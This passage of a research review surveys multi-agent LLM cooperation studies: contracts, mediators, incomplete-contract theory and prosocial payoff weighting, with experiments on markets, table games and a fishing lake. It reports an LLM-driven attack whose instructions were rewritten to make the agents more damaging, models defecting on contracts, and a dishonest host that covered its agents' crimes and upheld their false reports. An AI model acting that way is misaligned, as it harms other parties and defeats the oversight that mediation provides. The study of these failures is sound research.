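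Ng and Shen compared eight versions of the market, including ones with contracts, reputation scores, fines and a court, and added up to 16 hostile agents with fixed behaviour. Mediation did best. They then used a language model to run the hostile agents and repeatedly rewrote the agents' instructions to make the agents more damaging. The strongest attack lowered honest agents' payoffs by 13.3%, but the market did not collapse. This is some evidence that mediation can survive deliberate attack, though they tested only one model, and the attackers could not corrupt the mediator.

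Contracts also become harder to use when they govern a series of moves. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares. Each pays for its moves with chips but starts with no chips of the other's colour, so the two may need to pay for each other's moves. They can simply promise to do so, or negotiate a contract first. When the contract listed exact squares and software enforced it, the average joint payoff over all boards rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

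A contract written in ordinary language, which another model interpreted move by move, could be worse than no contract. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both players finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with the precise contract and 46% with the ordinary-language one. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to reach the goal, but models with the ordinary-language contract were more likely to treat it as sufficient and turn down the extra trades they needed.

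All of these contracts are enforced automatically. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts that the agents could break. Language models negotiated a catering contract as customer and supplier, then decided each week whether to keep to it. Depending on the model and setting, they defected against a cooperative partner in 16–90% of runs, even when the contract was easy to fulfil. Direct instructions not to defect, or institutional incentives, lowered the rate to 2.8–13.1%, but the agents also earned considerably less. CoopEval's high score for contracts therefore depends heavily on payments that players cannot refuse to make.

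Mediators may also be dishonest. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town in which agents running the Grok language model could steal, attack each other and burn buildings. In one experiment, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the system that checked every action and judged reports of crimes. An honest host prevented all crime, but a dishonest one let through 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of their false reports against innocent agents.

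The other agents kept filing reports that had no effect, and none proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it. When every organisation checked a shared record of signed actions for itself, the same attempts to cheat produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the system behind this record, and the agents had no means of attacking it, so the experiment is better evidence of the harm a dishonest host can do than of the shared record's security.

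## Contracts that cannot tell situations apart

Even an honest enforcer can act only on what a contract covers. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves out circumstances that matter. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that this incompleteness limits what any rules can achieve among self-interested agents, and that developers should therefore build AI agents that care about each other's payoffs. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2018) had already compared the goals that designers write for an AI system to incomplete contracts.

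### Hidden effort and hidden situations

In Huang and colleagues' main example, two firms assign AI agents to a joint software project. Each agent can work hard, work little, or contribute nothing and still use the result. A contract can rule out contributing nothing, but it can't require hard work, because nobody can prove how hard an agent worked. If the remaining choices have the payoffs of the standard prisoner's dilemma, with hard work as cooperation, both agents work little, and each firm gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both worked hard.

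A contract may also have to treat different situations alike. Suppose a lake can hold 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch multiply by 2.5 in a good month or 1.5 in a bad one. When the lake is full, people can take 60 tons in a good month and it will still refill, but only about 33 in a bad month. If the contract can't depend on the growth rate, a limit of 33 tons makes people catch less than they safely could in good months, while a limit of 60 leaves the lake at only 60 tons after a bad one.

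Huang and colleagues divide all possible situations into sets. A contract's terms can differ between sets but not within one. A set is "incontractible" if no single combination of actions is best in every situation it contains, as with the good and bad months. A contract may be unable to distinguish situations because the parties can't prove a fact to a court, because a clause would cost too much to write or enforce, or because the parties left the terms vague on purpose.

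### What the theorem proves

For each situation ω, let W\*(ω) be the highest possible total payoff. Let W(M, ω) be the highest total in any Nash equilibrium among self-interested agents under a set of rules M. The remaining loss is

Δ(M) = average over ω of [W\*(ω) − W(M, ω)].

The theorem is that Δ(M) is positive for every available M. Its key assumption is that, whatever the rules, there is some chance of a situation in which no efficient outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Even the best equilibrium then falls short of W\*, so the average loss is positive. The proof is almost immediate, and the importance of the result depends on how often the assumption holds.

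An incontractible set does not always cause a loss. Suppose two firms both profit most from using whichever technical standard suits the market, and both can see which one that is. Even if a contract cannot name the right standard in advance, neither firm has a reason to choose the wrong one. A loss can also occur without an incontractible set, because hidden effort can cause one even when only one situation is possible.

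Huang and colleagues prove that the assumption holds in prisoner's dilemmas if the available evidence looks the same whether or not a player defects, so no payment can depend on whether they do. It also holds if the largest possible penalty is smaller than the gain from defecting, which is 1 in the standard version.

They grant that the assumption fails if a contract can cover everything relevant, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. The enforcer may not need to see each agent's effort. Suppose it can verify only the two firms' total payoff and fines each firm 2 if that total is below 4. If both agents work hard, each firm gets 2. If one agent works little instead, that agent's firm gets 3 − 2 = 1, so it is now an equilibrium for both to work hard.

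Even where the theorem applies, the loss may be small. The theorem guarantees a loss of at least the probability of the rarest situation multiplied by the smallest loss from any inefficient outcome. If these are 1% and 0.5, the minimum is 0.005. The first version of the abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* claimed that no "realistic" mechanism could eliminate the loss, but the conference version claims only that no "common" mechanism can.

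Economists disagree about how much unforeseen situations matter. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that people who can estimate the probabilities of their future payoffs may be able to write an optimal contract even if they can't describe the events behind those payoffs. Maskin (2002), in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, adds that the parties may still do worse than with a contract that covered every contingency. Huang and colleagues reply that the argument requires the parties to commit not to renegotiate, which other economists doubt they can do. The argument also concerns the difficulty of describing situations and doesn't make hidden effort easier to prove.

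### Agents that value the total payoff

The proposed remedy is an agent that maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of all players. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, such an agent compares these values.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 + 4λ | 3λ |
| **Agent defects** | 3 + 3λ | 1 + 2λ |

Cooperation is better in both columns if λ is greater than 1. When the other player cooperates, for example, an agent with λ = 0.5 gets 4 by cooperating and 4.5 by defecting, while one with λ = 1.5 gets 8 by cooperating and 7.5 by defecting. At λ = 1, the agent is indifferent, because it values the other player's payoff half as much as its own, and cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

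*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) calculates this threshold for many games. An efficient outcome is stable if, for every tempting deviation, λ is at least the deviator's gain divided by the resulting fall in total payoff. If a game has finitely many actions and a single best outcome, some finite λ is enough.

No finite λ is enough in one of their games, where players choose how much of a shared resource to use. Each player's payoff is their own share multiplied by the fraction that nobody uses, so the total payoff is highest when half the resource is in use. If two players each take 0.25 and one switches to 0.26, that player gains 0.0024 while the total payoff falls by only 0.0001. λ must be at least 24 to prevent this, and even larger to prevent smaller increases. But the remaining loss can be tiny. At λ = 10, the two players together use about 51% of the resource,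 and their total payoff is within 0.1% of the highest possible.

Valuing the total doesn't always lead players to the best equilibrium either. In the game where two countries choose between war and peace, mutual war gives a total of 4. If only one country switched to peace, the total would fall to 3, so mutual war remains an equilibrium however large λ is. Huang and colleagues require cooperation to always raise the total in a social dilemma, so their definition excludes this game.

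The agents must also know the facts that the contract leaves out. An agent who wants the largest total catch can't adjust to a good or bad month without knowing the growth rate.

### Table games with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues ran 27,000 one-shot games with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. In each game, two copies of a model read a business scenario and its payoffs. Some games were prisoner's dilemmas, and others were stag hunts, in which cooperating is best if the other player also cooperates. In the harder version, each player also chose high or low effort, which a contract could not mention.

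The models had no contract, negotiated a non-binding one, or negotiated one that another model turned into a program. The program could change the players' actions, fine them or transfer points between them, but had no information about their effort. For the harder version, the table shows how often the players reached the outcome with the highest total.

| | Told to maximise own payoff | Given neither goal | Told to maximise total payoff |
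|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | | | |
| No contract | 0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Non-binding contract | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100% |
| Contract enforced by a program | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
| **Stag hunt** | | | |
| No contract | 15.1% | 28.1% | 100% |
| Non-binding contract | 16.7% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Contract enforced by a program | 32.1% | 82.4% | 97.7% |

With an enforced contract, selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 98% in the stag hunt, but often with low effort. Prosocial agents, told to maximise the total payoff, reached the best outcome more often than selfish agents, by about 61 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 66 in the stag hunt. When agents could not choose their effort, Huang and colleagues found a gap of only 16 points in both games, which was not statistically significant.

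These percentages exaggerate the loss because they count a nearly perfect outcome as a failure. If we add effort to the standard prisoner's dilemma using Huang and colleagues' method and multiply the payoffs by 12, we get the following game once a program makes both players cooperate.

| | Column player: high effort | Column player: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: high effort** | 22, 22 | 19, 24 |
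| **Row player: low effort** | 24, 19 | 18, 18 |

This game is a form of Chicken, not a prisoner's dilemma. In the best equilibria, one player works hard and the other doesn't, for a total payoff of 43 out of a possible 44. By the theorem's measure, the loss is about 2%. Preventing it would require λ ≥ 2, because a player who switches to low effort gains 2 while lowering the total by 1. Selfish models did worse in practice. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish models with enforced contracts earned 63% of what prosocial agents earned without contracts. In the stag hunt, they earned 87%.

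Models with neither goal (the middle column) usually reached the best outcome once they had a contract, even a non-binding one that couldn't mention effort. Their instructions may partly explain this, since one of the published prompts tells the model to honour its commitment. Huang and colleagues also estimated λ from how the models played without a contract or a goal. The estimate was at least 4.1 for GPT-4o, but between 0 and 0.11 for the other four. The researchers conclude that most models need explicit prosocial instructions, but the results with non-binding contracts suggest that an agreement can have much the same effect.

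### Five agents and a lake

In another set of experiments, five agents fished in a lake for up to 12 months. The lake started with 100 tons of fish, its maximum, and collapsed if the stock fell below 5 tons. In the steady version, the remaining fish doubled each month, so each agent could take 10 tons a month, for a total of 600 tons among them over the 12 months, and the lake would always refill. In the other version, the growth rate varied. The number of prosocial agents ranged from zero to five, and the rest were selfish. Contracts needed three of the five votes.

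The table shows average changes in total catch, in tons, with 95% margins of error. The contract results are changes relative to having no contract.

| Change | Steady growth | Varying growth |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-binding contract** | +31.8 ± 20.9 | +30.3 ± 27.8 |
| **Contract enforced by a program** | −27.7 ± 21.5 | −4.6 ± 24.8 |

Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the catch by far more, an average of 119.6 ± 41.1 tons across both versions and all contract types. It also kept the lake productive for about four months longer.

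Enforced contracts did prolong the lake's life. With steady growth, groups of selfish agents kept it going for an average of 8.3 months when a program enforced their contract and 6.2 months without a contract. But the contracts' catch limits were often much too low. In one example, Grok agents agreed to take 6 tons each while the lake recovered from 70 tons, and 10 later. The program instead fixed every catch at 6 until the agents replaced it, although a full lake could supply 10 each. When a contract was clearly inefficient, agents renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds.

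The fall in these selfish groups' total catch is better evidence that the contracts were badly written than the efficiency scores Huang and colleagues report, which were 0.65 with enforced contracts and 0.84 without any. Their formula compares the catch with what the remaining stock could sustain, so a group that emptied the lake in the first month would get a perfect score of 1.

A good contract could have secured the sustainable catch in the steady version, so the losses there show that the models wrote poor contracts and are not evidence for the theorem. The experiment also doesn't show how agents with a moderate λ would behave, because the prosocial agents were told that they would receive the whole group's catch as a reward, which corresponds to an unlimited λ.

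Enforcement also affected behaviour directly. In a smaller test, Grok agents received a fixed contract and learned either that someone would enforce it or that nobody would. Expecting enforcement reduced violations from 27.3% to 4.0% in the table games and from 84.7% to 51.3% at the lake.

### Relying on goodwill

Huang and colleagues prove that everyone in a prisoner's dilemma is better off if all are prosocial than if all are selfish. But a prosocial agent among selfish ones may fare badly. In the standard game, an agent with λ above 1 cooperates even with a known defector, so it gets 0 while the defector gets 3. At the lake, if one agent took 30 tons a month, four others who cared only about the total should cut their catches to 5 tons each to keep the total at 50. The greedy agent would then get six times as much as anyone else. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that maximising the total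 can be unfair, and that even one selfish agent can cause a collapse.

Competition may also make prosocial agents rarer. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies for three games of cooperation, with instructions to favour either the group or themselves. They simulated 512 users who tended to copy the models and instructions of users with higher payoffs. In groups of 64, 9–19% of users still favoured the group at the end, and total payoffs were 4–23% of the way from the worst possible total to the best.

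Groups of four did better, with 18–56% of users favouring the group and total payoffs at 57–91%. In small groups, cooperative users are more likely to end up together by chance and do well enough that others copy them. The agents were anonymous and had no contracts or mediator, so the study doesn't show whether prosocial instructions would persist with either.

Tewolde argues in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the designer of an open platform can't assume that every agent has the same moral instructions, or that those instructions will survive stronger pressure to maximise payoffs. Mechanisms that give selfish agents a reason to cooperate don't depend on the goodwill of every developer. CoopEval's results with contracts and mediators support this argument, and so do the results from Ng and Shen's market, where agents were told that they had no obligation to cooperate. But in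 both cases the mechanism could act on everything that mattered. For example, the market's mediator could deliver the goods itself, so hidden effort was not a problem.

Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's code for a prosocial goal before working together. In an open system, this would protect prosocial agents from exploitation only if the inspection were reliable and they could refuse to deal with agents that failed it. As with other conditional commitments, an owner might also change the code after the inspection.
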